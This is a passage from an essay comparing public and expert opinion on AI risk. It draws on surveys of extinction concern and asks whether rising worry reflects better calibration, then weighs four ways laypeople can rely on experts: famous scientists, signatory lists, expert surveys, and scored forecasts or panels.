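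Some of the gap between public and expert opinion comes from differences in values. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 scenarios from a list of 71 possible effects of AI. The experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. The public also gave risks half as much weight as benefits, while the experts gave them a third as much.

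As a simplified example, suppose the public and experts agree that some use of AI has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 9. The public's verdict is 4 − 9/2, or −0.5, and the experts' is 4 − 9/3, or +1. The two groups would disagree about whether to welcome it even though they agree on the facts, so telling the public what experts believe would not close the gap.

The public also seems more worried than experts about large-scale dangers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which US voters considered risks to society as a whole more likely and more serious than AI experts did, though both groups favoured regulation. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard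 undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

Americans have become more concerned about AI, and Republicans and Democrats are now about equally concerned. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. The share among all adults had risen from 37% in 2021 to half, and Pew found that much of the increase came from Democrats, whose share rose from 31% to 51%. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two-thirds of the 1,330 adults in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done too little about AI, with little difference between the parties.

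Fear of extinction in particular is less common, but it is spreading. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who listed AI rose from 7% to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to the group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. With 300 participants, chance alone would not easily produce the latest rise. The group suspects that faster progress in AI and the summer's widely reported incidents caused it, but admits that its method is rough and that some participants don't take the questions seriously.

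### Why more worry is not the same as better calibration

Advocacy groups often call a rise in concern a rise in awareness, which implies that people are learning something true. Whether people are learning something true depends on where they started and how far they moved. In the surveys that Otto describes, participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The average answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 16.2%, so participants started 2.7 points below it and ended 4.1 points above it. They also moved away from the researchers' median of 5%. The comparison is rough because the researchers' question included severe disempowerment and set no deadline, but it gives no reason to think that the videos and articles brought people closer to expert opinion.

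At the Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate rose from 50% before the talks to 70% afterwards, moving much further from the researchers' view. Newcomers to the subject changed their minds most. The audience may turn out to be right, but one evening of talks is a weak reason to think so.

People who become more worried could still move closer to the evidence on some questions. The public underestimated the speed of AI progress more than experts did, so someone who became more worried because they learned how fast AI was improving would have corrected an error. Someone else might give a pollster the same answer only because Musk sounded frightened, without having learned anything about AI.

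Pollsters could find out which of these is happening by asking people questions with known answers, such as how AI scored on a test, what the median researcher believes, or whether a reported incident happened. Experimenters could also mix weak or false warnings with sound ones. A good way of relying on experts should make people more worried by a sound warning than by a weak one.

### Four ways to rely on experts

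Trusting a famous individual is the easiest way to rely on experts, and fame does attract attention. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Americans usually can't name a living scientist, so a scientist they recognise has an unusual chance to reach them. But there is very little evidence that fame makes beliefs more accurate. Kahan's participants accepted experts who agreed with them, the content of Brodeur's texts mattered far more than the speaker, and most famous warnings about AI were too vague to score. No experiment described here gave people the same warning about AI from a celebrity and from an unknown specialist, then tested what they had learned.

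Counting signatories can't show how common a view is, though it appears more scientific because it produces a number. Nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined to sign, and climate contrarians collected more than 30,000 signatures against a near-consensus. Experiments on consensus messages don't fill this gap, because they gave people percentages of a defined group. A list of signatories can still prove that a view has respectable supporters, which was useful in 2023, when many people thought it had none.

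Surveying such a group has the best experimental support. The 43 experiments show that people who hear a survey's result get a much more accurate idea of what experts think, even if their own beliefs hardly change. Anderson tells citizens to check whether the questions favoured an answer, whether the sample was representative and whether it included only trustworthy experts. The surveys of AI researchers do fairly well on the first two and poorly on the third, since publishing at a machine learning conference doesn't show that someone has studied the control of advanced AI. Restricting the sample to safety researchers would skew it towards worry, because many of them were already worried when they entered the field. A survey can report the two groups' answers separately. Nobody has yet tested whether the public can understand a wide spread of expert opinion as easily as "97%".

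Scored forecasts and assessment panels come closest to what Goldman and Anderson recommend. Scores let a layperson compare track records without understanding the subject, and a good panel has to answer criticism before it publishes. In the forecasting tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than most individual forecasters' predictions, but the organisers could not use accuracy on short-run questions to tell whose view of extinction to trust. Panels such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report can tell readers where experts disagree but cannot settle the disagreement. There is also almost no evidence about whether ordinary people would read such sources, or change their minds if they did.

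One experiment could compare all four by randomly assigning people to see a famous scientist's warning, a list of signatories, the full results of an expert survey, a panel's findings with its members' past forecasting scores, or, in a control group, nothing. Everyone would then answer questions with known answers, estimate what experts believe, and make forecasts that come due within a year. Detecting effects as small as those of consensus messages on belief would require about 1,100 people in each of the five groups, or 5,500 in total. That is roughly half as many as took part in the experiments on whether headlines about extinction distract people from AI's present harms.
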